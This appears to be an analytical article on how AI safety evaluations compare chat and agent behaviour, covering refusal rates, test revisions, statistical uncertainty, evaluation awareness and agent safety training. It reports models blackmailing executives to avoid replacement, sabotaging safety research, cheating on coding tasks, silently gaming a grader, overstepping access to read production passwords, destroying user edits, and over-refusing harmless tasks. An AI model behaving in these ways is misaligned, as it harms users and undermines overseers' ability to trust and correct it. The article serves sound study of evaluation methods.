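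In some runs, GPT-5.2 blanked out private details in its reply but passed the real values to a tool. Claude, by contrast, recognised the risk in its reasoning but went ahead anyway in 222 of 254 unsafe runs, according to the researchers' rough keyword classification. In one published example, it identified the request as a jailbreak and then tried to read production passwords, reasoning that the system's access controls would stop it if necessary.

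Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text and the tool calls from the same run, so their study isn't strictly a paired test and has no chat rate from which to calculate a gap. Gupta and colleagues incorrectly describe it as testing each request once in chat and once with tools.

The study also doesn't measure change over time. It includes one model from each developer, all from the same generation, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 on Sonnet 4. The benchmark's code and scoring rules are public, so another team could use them to test older and newer releases.

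Gupta and colleagues ran a paired test on five open-weight models, with 384 matched harmful requests for each. The last column of this table is calculated from their refusal and unsafe-call rates.

| | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Conditioned divergence | Chat-to-agent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 30 points |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | −21 points |
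| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 5 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% | −20 points |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% | −22 points |

All five models acted unsafely on some requests that they had refused in chat. Three still have a negative gap, because they complied with many requests in chat and called tools on relatively few. Depending on the model, 11% to 59% of harmful requests led to a tool call. When a model made a call, the call was unsafe 73% to 100% of the time.

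System prompts also changed these results. A safety instruction cut conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 37% to 11% in Llama. Qwen's fell proportionally less, from 63% to 39%. A prompt encouraging tool use raised Mistral's from 25% to 49%.

The order of the models in the table isn't evidence of progress over time. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and come from five different developers, so the effect of age can't be separated from the effect of who trained them. Two of the newest, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, are far apart, at 52% and 13%. The study includes no recent leading commercial models, so it can't test whether the agent training used for those models has worked.

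### Was Claude safer, or did it just use its tools less?

With Cartagena and Teixeira's neutral prompt, 80% of Claude's runs and 31% of GPT-5.2's contained no forbidden call. But Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of its runs, compared with 22% for GPT-5.2 and 7% for DeepSeek. A run without tool calls automatically counts as safe.

Among runs with at least one call, the six models were much closer: 24% of Claude's were free of forbidden calls and 11% of GPT-5.2's. Suppose Claude had called tools as often as GPT-5.2 and had been as safe in the extra runs as in the runs where it did call them:

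Safe runs = 22% without calls + 24% of the remaining 78% ≈ 41%

Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 would shrink from 49 points to about 10. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore attribute most of the lead to avoiding tools.

A model can appear safer because it uses its tools less. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, DeepSeek's share of safe runs rose from 21% to 50%. But the prompt also reduced its average number of tool calls from 3.4 to 1.8 per run, and the share of runs without any call rose from 7% to 35%. Among runs with calls, the share of safe ones rose only from 14% to 22%.

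But an agent shouldn't use its tools when a request is harmful, so looking only at runs with tool calls excludes the cases where the model made the right decision at the start. An agent that refused 99 harmful requests and carried out the hundredth would score zero on this measure. It matters more whether Claude avoids tools only when requests are harmful, or would also leave legitimate work undone.

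Claude made no forbidden calls in its 648 runs on the same study's legitimate tasks, but it could have done so by doing nothing, so this result is of limited help. Other tests are more informative. In Yildirim's AgentHarm runs, Sonnet 4.5 refused only 11.4% of harmless tasks. Nawal and colleagues tested the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, along with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These three models called the web tool on 93% to 99% of harmless requests and 21% to 44% of harmful ones, with the same page address in both cases.

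Claude's avoidance therefore seems mostly selective, and its lead on harmful requests seems mostly real. But once it starts making tool calls on a harmful request, it usually makes a forbidden one, as the other models do.

### Chat safety has not risen steadily either

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested only chat. The researchers work at Appen, a company that supplies training data and human ratings to AI developers. They gave the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, to four models and then to a later model from each developer. Human annotators rated the replies for harm. The table shows how often the prompts drew out harmful content.

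| | Text only | With images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% | 19% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% | 9% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% | 62% → 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% | 39% → 34% |

The newer GPT and Claude models did worse overall, while the newer models from Mistral AI and Alibaba did slightly better. GPT-5's decline came entirely from prompts with images, but Claude's occurred on prompts both with and without images. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often than their predecessors.

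These figures need some caution because Ford and colleagues give much lower rates for the older GPT and Claude models elsewhere in the paper, including 4.3% instead of 30% for GPT-4o on text. If the 4.3% figure were right, GPT-5 would be far worse than GPT-4o on text instead of slightly better. The rates in the table are probably the right ones, since they match the changes between generations that the paper reports. The two rounds also used different annotators. A stricter second group could have made newer models look worse, but it would not easily explain why two of the four improved.

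The gap may have narrowed in the Claude Sonnet models because chat became less safe while agent safety stayed about the same. From Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, the harm score on AgentHarm hardly changed, but adversarial chat prompts succeeded 10 points more often. The two tests use prompts that are too different to calculate a gap, so only a paired test could confirm this.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found improvement in some of the same developers' models using a different chat test. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade someone of a harmful idea, such as joining a terrorist group. In August 2025, even the model that tried least often did so in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried.

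Google's models moved in the opposite direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 35% of the clearly harmful requests, while Gemini 3 Pro attempted nearly all of them. Gemini 3 Pro still attempted 75% when the prompt didn't mention a research study or demand maximum effort. It attempted about 90% on the low reasoning setting and 25% on the high one. The rates for earlier Gemini Pro versions rose and fell with no clear trend.

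A good chat result can't replace an agent test, even when comparing two models of the same generation. In the same persuasion test, Kowal and colleagues found Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller and faster version, much less willing to attempt harmful persuasion than Gemini 3 Pro. But when Yildirim ran the two as agents on AgentHarm, Flash had a harm score of 51.8%, more than twice Pro's 23.3%.

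## Could the improvement come from the tests themselves?

Some of the improvement could come from the tests. The gains in Anthropic's small models and the fall in harm scores from GPT-4o to GPT-5 are too large to be due to chance, and in each case the same developer or team tested both models. The jump in computer-use refusals from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is less impressive than it looks, because Opus 4.8 had done unusually badly. Newer models are also better at recognising tests, and it is unclear how much this affects their refusals.

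### When the test changes

Anthropic warns under many of its tables that earlier models' scores differ from those in previous cards because it has updated its evaluations. The table shows how much the same model's refusal rate for malicious coding requests changed between two cards.

| | Earlier card | Later card | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 80.94% (April) | 89.34% (May) | +8.4 points |
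| Mythos Preview | 96.72% (April) | 95.41% (May) | −1.3 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.08% (May) | 89.42% (July) | −5.7 points |
| Opus 5 | 89.00% (July) | 83.6% (September) | −5.4 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37% (July) | 90.7% (September) | −1.7 points |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% (July) | 90.7% (September) | +0.5 points |

Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 are only 0.4 points apart in the July card. Comparing each model's score in its own card makes Opus 5 appear to refuse 6 points less than Opus 4.8, but nearly all of that difference comes from the revision. The revision also changes the apparent gap between chat and coding. Opus 4.8's July chat score of 97.46% is 2.4 points above its May coding score and 8 points above its July coding score.

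Revisions to a test can also distort comparisons within a single card. In April, Anthropic added 12 harder malicious cases to the coding test. Older models often complied with the new ransomware requests, which lowered their scores. If a developer picks new cases because its current models fail them, the next model will probably look better even if it is no safer overall. It is unclear whether Anthropic chose these cases that way, but the measured progress depended on the version of the test. Mythos Preview led Sonnet 4.6 by 15.8 points in April and by 6.1 points in May.

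The revisions to the tests probably changed something besides the malicious requests. Between May and July, Opus 4.8 refused fewer malicious requests and its success rate on permitted ones rose from 92.12% to 99.82%, as if the model had become less cautious. Between April and May, Sonnet 4.6 had refused more malicious requests and completed fewer permitted ones. Harder malicious requests alone would not affect the scores on permitted requests, but new grading, instructions or tools could change both scores.

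The computer-use test was much more stable. Anthropic kept the same 112 tasks from spring to September, and older models' scores in later cards match the original scores to two decimal places. Anthropic probably reused the old results instead of running the models again. If so, the July card doesn't independently confirm Opus 4.8's score of 81.70% from May.

Results from before and after that period are harder to compare. HackerNoon's *Claude Opus 4.6*, an article about that model's February release, gives Haiku 4.5's refusal rate for harmful computer tasks as 77.68%. In October, Anthropic gave 58.9% for the same model. Haiku 5.5's 82.6% is therefore 24 points above the October figure but only 5 above the older one. The side-by-side October comparison is fairer, but the size of the improvement depends on the test.

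If revising the test can lower Haiku 4.5's score by 19 points, the revision could also explain more of the decline from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 than Mythos 5.1's nearly steady score suggests.

The Opus 5.5 card has better evidence that the model refuses less. Anthropic reports that, of the models it evaluated, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped with permitted security tasks most often. This statement covers coding and computer use together, so it doesn't confirm that refusals declined in computer use specifically.

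The choice of test matters as much as the test's version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the same model achieved its best scores to date on the automated audit. That audit covers many kinds of misbehaviour besides helping with harmful requests, so both results can be true.

### How much could be chance

The Claude Code test runs each of its 61 malicious prompts ten times. For a score of 89%, the 95% margin of error is:

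Margin = 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ n)

If all 610 runs are independent, n is 610 and the margin is about 2.5 points. If a model does the same thing every time it gets a given prompt, the repeats add no information, so n is 61 and the margin is about 8 points.

The true margin lies between these. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, the test is equivalent to about 610 ÷ (1 + 9ρ) independent runs. A correlation of 0.5 gives 111 runs and a margin of 5.8 points. The older models' trouble with ransomware suggests that failures cluster in particular prompts, so the smaller margin probably understates the uncertainty about how a model would handle malicious requests in general.

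This can decide whether a result counts as progress. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 had improved on Opus 4.7, with 95.08% of malicious coding requests refused instead of 91.15%. The difference is 2.7 standard errors if all the runs are independent, but only 0.9 if the prompts are the independent units. (A standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, and researchers usually want a difference of about two before they take it seriously.)

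The next table applies the cautious method to the main claims of progress, treating the two models' results as independent samples and counting each prompt or task once. The Haiku rows assume that the October tests still had 61 prompts and 112 tasks, and the last row assumes 44 underlying tasks.

| | Change | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5, computer use | 23.7 points more refusals | 4.0 |
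| Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5, coding | 17.7 points more refusals | 2.3 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, computer use | 12.05 points more refusals | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, coding | 0.42 points fewer refusals | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5, AgentHarm | 20 points lower harm score | 2.4 |

For Opus 5 in computer use, the calculation is:

Standard error = √(0.817 × 0.183 ÷ 112 + 0.9375 × 0.0625 ÷ 112) ≈ 4.3 points

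12.05 ÷ 4.3 ≈ 2.8

The margin of error on the rise is about 8.4 points, so the true improvement could be from about 4 to 20 points. Even after allowing for the ten possible pairs among the five models in the July table, a difference this large would appear by chance in at most about 5% of such tables.

These figures are probably too cautious in one respect. Both models attempted the same tasks, and if one model refuses a task, the other is likely to refuse it too. A paired calculation would normally give a smaller standard error, but it requires each model's result on each task, which the published averages don't provide.

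The difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. A bigger problem is that the comparison starts from Opus 4.8, which refused 81.70% of harmful computer tasks, while Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 had refused between 87% and 89%. Anthropic attributes the drop largely to Opus 4.8 starting tasks without examining what they were for. For example, it often treated requests to collect public data as ordinary technical work.

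Opus 5 gained 12 points, but 7.6 of them only made up for this dip. Its lead over Opus 4.7 is 4.5 points, or 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Mythos Preview had already scored 93.75% in April, the same as Opus 5 in July. So the July result shows that Opus 5 refused more than its immediate predecessor, but it is weak evidence of a longer upward trend in Anthropic's large models.

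### What surrounds the model

Before April 2026, Anthropic's coding test included an optional safeguard. When the agent read a file, the harness added a reminder to consider whether the contents were malicious. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic ran the test with and without this reminder and found no extra benefit from it for Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then published only the better result for each model, so Sonnet 4.6's score includes the reminder and the other two scores don't. The card therefore doesn't show how much the reminder helped Sonnet 4.6. Publishing the better of two results also inflates a score even if the reminder does nothing, though by less than a point on average in a test of 610 runs.

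In May, Anthropic dropped the reminder for every model because it no longer helped any of them. Sonnet 4.6's score still rose by 8.4 points. Its April score was already the better of its results with and without the reminder, so removing the reminder can't explain the rise, and something else about the test must have changed.

A different instruction had a large and uneven effect in the same generation of models. Anthropic gave agents coding tasks that had no honest solution and measured how often they cheated to make it look as if they had succeeded. The transcription in *Claude Code* includes results with and without an instruction not to cheat:

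| | Cheated without the instruction | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Mythos Preview cheated 7.5 points less often than Opus 4.6 without the instruction and 17.5 points less often with it. Giving both models the same prompt doesn't solve this problem, because the newer model may simply follow instructions better. This test measured cheating, but a safety instruction could exaggerate progress on harmful requests in the same way.

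Anthropic's standard prompts have also changed. Since April, it has run the coding test with Claude Code's system prompt by default, so comparing a new score with an older one obtained without that prompt would attribute the prompt's effect to the model. Before releasing Opus 4.8, and again before Opus 5, Anthropic rewrote parts of the claude.ai system prompt to correct weaknesses that testers had found in the new model's replies about mental health. A claude.ai score therefore depends on these fixes as well as on the model itself.

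Test results can also depend on whether a model reasons before answering. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on the Opus 4.6 card, notes that prompt injections succeeded 21.7% of the time with extended reasoning and 14.8% without it, although Anthropic cautions that the effect has not replicated. In the 2026 computer-use tables, Anthropic averages results with and without reasoning for Opus and Sonnet but uses only results with reasoning for Mythos 5 and 5.1. This mismatch affects comparisons between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but not those between Opus models.

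Outside testers also may not know which safeguards are running. When the security company Gray Swan AI tested several developers' models for prompt injection, it apparently reached the models of Anthropic's competitors through public endpoints, the connections that ordinary customers use. Anthropic notes that these endpoints "may or may not include additional safeguards". The same uncertainty applies to any test of harmful requests through a public endpoint.

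Safeguards can lower a score too. When one of Anthropic's filters blocks a request to Opus 5, it can pass the request to Opus 4.8 instead. In its automated audit, Anthropic found that this arrangement was somewhat more likely to comply with requests for help with forbidden cyberattacks than Opus 5 alone. Anthropic still considers the whole system safer, because the less capable Opus 4.8 can give an attacker less help.

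Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 largely avoids these problems, since Anthropic ran the computer-use test without extra safeguards and averaged the two reasoning settings for both models. These problems could more easily explain the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, because OpenAI could have added a filter between the two releases, and a safer harness alone was enough to eliminate GPT-4o's disadvantage.

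### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. If newer models are better at detecting tests, scores could rise from one release to the next even if the models behave no better in real use.

The UK AI Security Institute measured this in five Claude models, and Anthropic published the results in the Opus 5 card. The institute tested whether each model would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research agent inside an imitation of Anthropic's systems. In some runs, the model started from scratch. In others, the testers gave it the beginning of a run in which it had apparently already started the sabotage, to see whether it would continue.

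Researchers also showed the models real records of agent work alongside synthetic copies and asked which were real. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The table shows these results next to the refusal rates from Anthropic's computer-use test.

| | Told real records from copies | Continued the sabotage | Refused harmful computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.8% | 89.29% |
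| Mythos Preview | 84% | 1.7% | 93.75% |
| Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.8% | 81.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 88% | 13.6% | 85.71% |
| Opus 5 | 95% | 0.1% | 93.75% |

The ability to recognise a test rose from 72% in Opus 4.7 to 95% in Opus 5, but good behaviour did not rise with it. Mythos 5 was second-best at spotting copies and by far the most likely to continue the sabotage. Opus 4.8 spotted copies much better than Opus 4.7 but refused fewer harmful computer tasks. Across the five models, the correlation between spotting copies and refusing harmful tasks is about 0.1.

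That is some evidence against evaluation awareness as the main explanation for refusal rates, but five models from one developer are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The institute also asked the models which records were real, and a model that can identify them when asked may not do so during ordinary work. Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of the runs it started from scratch and 2.8% of those it continued. The institute attributes these low rates mainly to new methods that made its scenarios more realistic.

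A model might also recognise a test without saying so. The institute says there is some evidence that models can act on such unspoken awareness, so it does not treat good results in its own test as proof of good behaviour in real use. In Anthropic's automated audit, Opus 5 mentioned tests less often than the three other recent Claude models compared. Anthropic could not explain why, and it says its judge model could miss unspoken awareness.

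Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one case, an early version of Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and point out the overlap. At the same moment, the tool produced descriptions such as "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report counted the receipt twice and didn't mention the overlap.

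This case suggests that a model can think about its grader without writing anything about it, but it doesn't show how common this is, because Anthropic used the tool mostly on runs its monitors had already flagged as concerning. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling their written reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

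A stronger method is to alter a model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.8 by inhibiting the model's internal representations of being in a test. In the model's system card, it judged overall that evaluation awareness and reasoning about graders appeared to have "only modest behavioral effects", though it called both trends worth watching.

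An agent that suspects it is being tested could score as either safer or less safe on harmful requests. It might refuse a task it would have carried out for a real user, or it might go ahead because it believes the tools are fake and nobody will be hurt.

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the ability to recognise copies rose by 9 points while refusals of malicious coding requests stayed flat, so there was no improvement in coding for rising awareness to explain. Awareness might explain the gain in computer use, because Opus 5 was both the best at recognising copies and one of the two models that refused the most tasks. Anthropic could check by rerunning the 112 computer tasks on Opus 5 with its awareness of tests inhibited. If the refusal rate stayed near 94%, awareness would be an unlikely explanation for the score.

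## Does safety training on agent tasks close the gap?

Safety training on agent tasks can make models refuse many more harmful tasks. In one experiment, it raised a small open-weight model's refusal rate from zero to about 80%. It is less certain that this training closes the gap, because studies of it did not test the models on the same requests in chat. Training on conversations alone can also make agents safer, so the improvement does not always depend on including tools in the training examples.

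The evidence on whether safety training closes the gap is weaker for the leading commercial models. Anthropic has shown that new training data can nearly eliminate blackmail in staged scenarios. But unrequested blackmail has no counterpart in chat, and Claude models that no longer commit it still carry out some harmful tasks for users.

### How agent-specific training differs

In ordinary safety training, a model responds to harmful requests in a chat, and a person or another model rates its replies. Training makes the highly rated replies more likely. The model has no tools in these chats, so the training doesn't cover whether to take an action.

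Agent-specific safety training uses examples that include tools, and often several steps with the results each tool returned. The harm may be obvious from the request or may emerge only from a series of ordinary-looking actions. The reward depends on what the model does as well as what it writes, so a written refusal earns no reward if the model also makes the harmful tool call.

When a model stops can matter as much as whether it stops. One agent may refuse a harmful task immediately, while another does half of it and then refuses. A single score for the outcome can rate the two runs about equally. To avoid this, Agarwal and colleagues had the model attempt each training task four times and asked a judge model to compare the attempts in pairs. Each attempt's safety reward came from its comparisons with the other three:

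Safety reward = number of wins + ½ × number of ties

The MOSAIC training method uses a reward from 0 to 3, and an early refusal should score higher than a late one. It also teaches the agent when to check a plan for risks and when to call the refusal tool.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI wrote a detailed malware policy for its codex-1 model and generated training examples that combined requests with code and computer environments. The model learned to refuse high-risk requests and to give only background or defensive help with some others. OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

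OpenAI also trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max directly on its actions. Earlier Codex models were more likely to try to destroy data when they found edits that a user had made during a task. So in training, a simulated user made conflicting edits, and OpenAI rewarded the model for leaving them alone. This training addresses accidental damage rather than harmful requests.

OpenAI's malware results can't show how much the specialised training helped. The oldest model in the comparison, codex-1, had already received that training, so its 98% refusal rate can't serve as a baseline. To measure the effect, OpenAI would need to test the same model trained without the malware examples.

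Nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tool calls, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic rewrote much of its safety data, and it has since used the new methods on every production model. It also changed its training tasks and rewards in other ways between the two releases, so comparing them can't show which change mattered.

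### Fine-tuning on harmful agent tasks

Academic researchers can isolate the effect of training more easily, because they can test one open-weight model before and after it.

*AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a large apparent gap between chat and agent use. GPT-4o mini and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash refused close to 90% or more of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a chat test, but less than 20% of the tasks in AgentHarm. The two tests use different requests, so the difference may partly reflect the requests rather than the move from chat to agent use.

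The researchers then built a training set from 240 patterns of action that recur in harmful activities. They filled in each pattern with simulated tools and had a language model write matching harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku supplied the refusals. They also used the patterns to produce harmless requests, including borderline cases such as legitimate security testing, and Mistral Large carried these out step by step. The full set contained 18,749 examples, including 4,010 of ordinary tool use from other datasets.

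The table shows the results for three small models on AgentHarm, before and after fine-tuning (further training on a particular set of examples).

| | Harmful tasks refused | Harm score | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 67.4% → 10.5% | 0.0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 41.9% → 6.7% | 0.0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
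| Functionary-Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 21.7% → 5.5% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

These changes are too large to be chance. Even the smallest rise in refusals, 35.8 points for Functionary-Small, is about four standard errors if we treat the test as only 44 underlying tasks. Two of the models also did better on harmless tasks after training, so they didn't simply learn to refuse everything. Functionary-Small did become noticeably more cautious, refusing one harmless task in eight.

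The researchers also retrained Qwen2.5-7B without the harmful examples. Its harm score rose almost to its original level, so the improvement came from those examples, not from general practice with tools. When they left out the harmless examples instead, the score on harmless tasks fell from 64.2% to around 35%. This retraining is the clearest evidence among these experiments that agent safety data makes agents behave more safely, because the researchers changed only parts of the training set.

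A safety instruction in the prompt was a poor substitute for training. Before fine-tuning, it raised Ministral-8B's refusal rate on harmful tasks from zero to 0.6%. After fine-tuning, the same instruction raised that rate from 79.5% to 88.6%, but the refusal rate on harmless tasks also rose, from 2.8% to 18.2%.

After training, the three models' harm scores on agent tasks are about 11, 7 and 6 points, so their gaps on this test can be no larger than that, even if they are perfectly safe in chat. That leaves little room for a gap, but it doesn't show how much of one the training removed. Ministral-8B refused no harmful agent tasks before training, but it may also have refused few of the same requests in chat, in which case its gap was small to begin with.

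AgentHarm's tasks are new to these models but resemble their training data, since both consist of openly malicious requests with simulated tools. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models handle tasks whose harm becomes clear only after several steps, especially since the harmful training examples taught them to refuse the request rather than stop partway through.

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another method, which trains an agent on its own failed runs. On AgentHarm, average harmful compliance across five categories fell from 71.9% to 12.5%, and refusals rose from 15.6% to 81.2%. The improvement was similar in every category, so one easy category does not account for the average. Two of the categories, "physical harm" and "illicit behavior", are not among AgentHarm's original eleven, so these figures are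 hard to compare with those from other studies.

### A result that depends on the starting point

Agarwal and colleagues trained three open-weight models on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of about 2,000 tasks, some harmful and some harmless. They then tested the models on AgentHarm and other benchmarks with different tools and tasks.

| | Harmful tasks refused | Harm score | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
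| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 18% → 9% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 9% → 8% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 6% → 9% | 43% → 19% |

After training, Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was slightly worse at refusing harmful tasks and much better at accepting harmless ones. It had refused 43% of the harmless tasks before training, so the trade-off was probably worthwhile. But the training would have looked like a failure in a study that reported only harmful tasks. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's harmful behaviour barely changed, and it refused more harmless tasks than before.

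The 13-point rise in refusals for Qwen2.5-7B could be due to chance if the test again had 44 underlying tasks. It is also much smaller than the 64-point rise that Zhang and colleagues achieved with the same model, mainly because the model already refused 74% of harmful tasks before training, compared with 21.6% in their study. After training, the refusal rates were similar, at 87% and 85.8%.

Much of that initial difference probably comes from Agarwal and colleagues' harness, which also made GPT-4o much safer without any training. A developer who introduces a new harness and new training together could easily credit the training with an improvement that came mostly from the harness.

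### Training for performance can weaken safety

Developers also train agents just to do tasks well, and this can make them less safe. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on harmless web-browsing and coding tasks. On RedCode-Exec, a test of harmful coding tasks, this raised the rate of completed attacks by 28% and lowered the refusal rate by 17%. After training on web tasks, the models were much more likely to respond to a harmful request by starting the task in their opening words and then continuing it.

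This suggests one way the gap can open. A model learns to refuse in chat, then trains extensively on agent tasks, nearly all of them legitimate. Nothing in those examples rewards refusal. Kutasov and colleagues argue that developers of commercial models are rapidly expanding training to make agents more capable, so they can't assume that the usual chat-based safety data will carry over as well as it once did.

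A developer may therefore need more agent-specific safety training just to keep refusal rates steady. If so, a flat refusal rate between releases wouldn't show that the training had no effect.

### Can training on conversations make agents safer?

The clearest case of chat safety training failing to carry over to agent tasks is in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks during training, and it began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Safety training on chat-like prompts then produced good behaviour in chat tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks.

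Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the last remedy, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. The researchers had deliberately given this model knowledge of ways to cheat, so the experiment shows that training can produce a large gap, but not that released models have one of the same size. The experiment also tested for more than how the model handles harmful requests from users.

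Chat training does carry over in some models. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned seven small open-weight models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary exchanges. None of the examples contained a tool call. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell substantially, while the models still used the tool on at least 94.9% of harmless requests:

| | Fall in tool calls on harmful requests |
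|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 points |
| Hermes-3 | 54.8 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 61.5 points |

Llama-3.1-8B still called the tool on about half of the harmful requests, and the other two did so on more than a quarter. Results for the remaining four models were inconclusive. On harmless requests, two of them also stopped calling the tool and one called it less often. The fourth produced malformed, repetitive output. The researchers trained each model only once and describe the work as a pilot. The figures also exclude harmful answers that a model writes without calling the tool.

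Claude's history also suggests that much of the benefit of safety training on conversations can carry over to agent tasks. In the 2024 browser study by Kumar and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus had a gap of at most 11 points between chat and browser use. Anthropic presumably used few or no tool examples in that model's safety training if it was still using almost none a year later.

By contrast, Xu and colleagues, cited by Cartagena and Teixeira, found that training only what a model says had little effect on what it does, and vice versa. Their experiment used only text, with no tools. Whether chat training carries over to agent tasks seems to depend on the model and on what it is taught in the conversations.

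### From 96% blackmail to none

Anthropic's experiments on this question began with harmful behavior that nobody had requested. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model managed email for a fictional company and had an ordinary business goal. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way to protect the model's goal.

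Most of the models used blackmail in this scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did until the researchers added a little to the prompt. No model misbehaved in control runs that had neither a threat to the model nor a conflict over goals.

The next table shows results for the Claude models. The figures up to Opus 4 come from the June 2025 study. The Sonnet 4.5 result comes from Kutasov and colleagues, and the last row comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research.

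| | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Near zero |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and later models | 0% |

Blackmail dropped suddenly in part because Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on artificial scenarios much like the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on those scenarios.

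Later models' training data may also include descriptions of the test, since Anthropic published it. In the June 2025 study, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated the situation was real. A perfect score on a famous scenario is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on a new one.

### What changed Claude's behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues avoided the second problem by using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for most of their experiments, because both had finished their initial training on text before the blackmail study came out. They trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each misbehaved in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without the extra training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

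| Extra training data | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | 3% |
| A larger set of scenarios with explanations | About 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user on an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

Simply showing the model good behaviour in nearly identical situations helped surprisingly little. Explanations of why the behaviour was right helped much more.

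The last row is the most relevant to the gap because its training examples were conversations in which the user, not the model, had to decide what to do. Training on them produced about the same result as training on the larger set of scenarios, using roughly 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit.

The chat format alone doesn't explain this success. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to match its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, training reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 19%. Similarly, when Anthropic ran a smaller version of its standard safety training on a Haiku-sized model, misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

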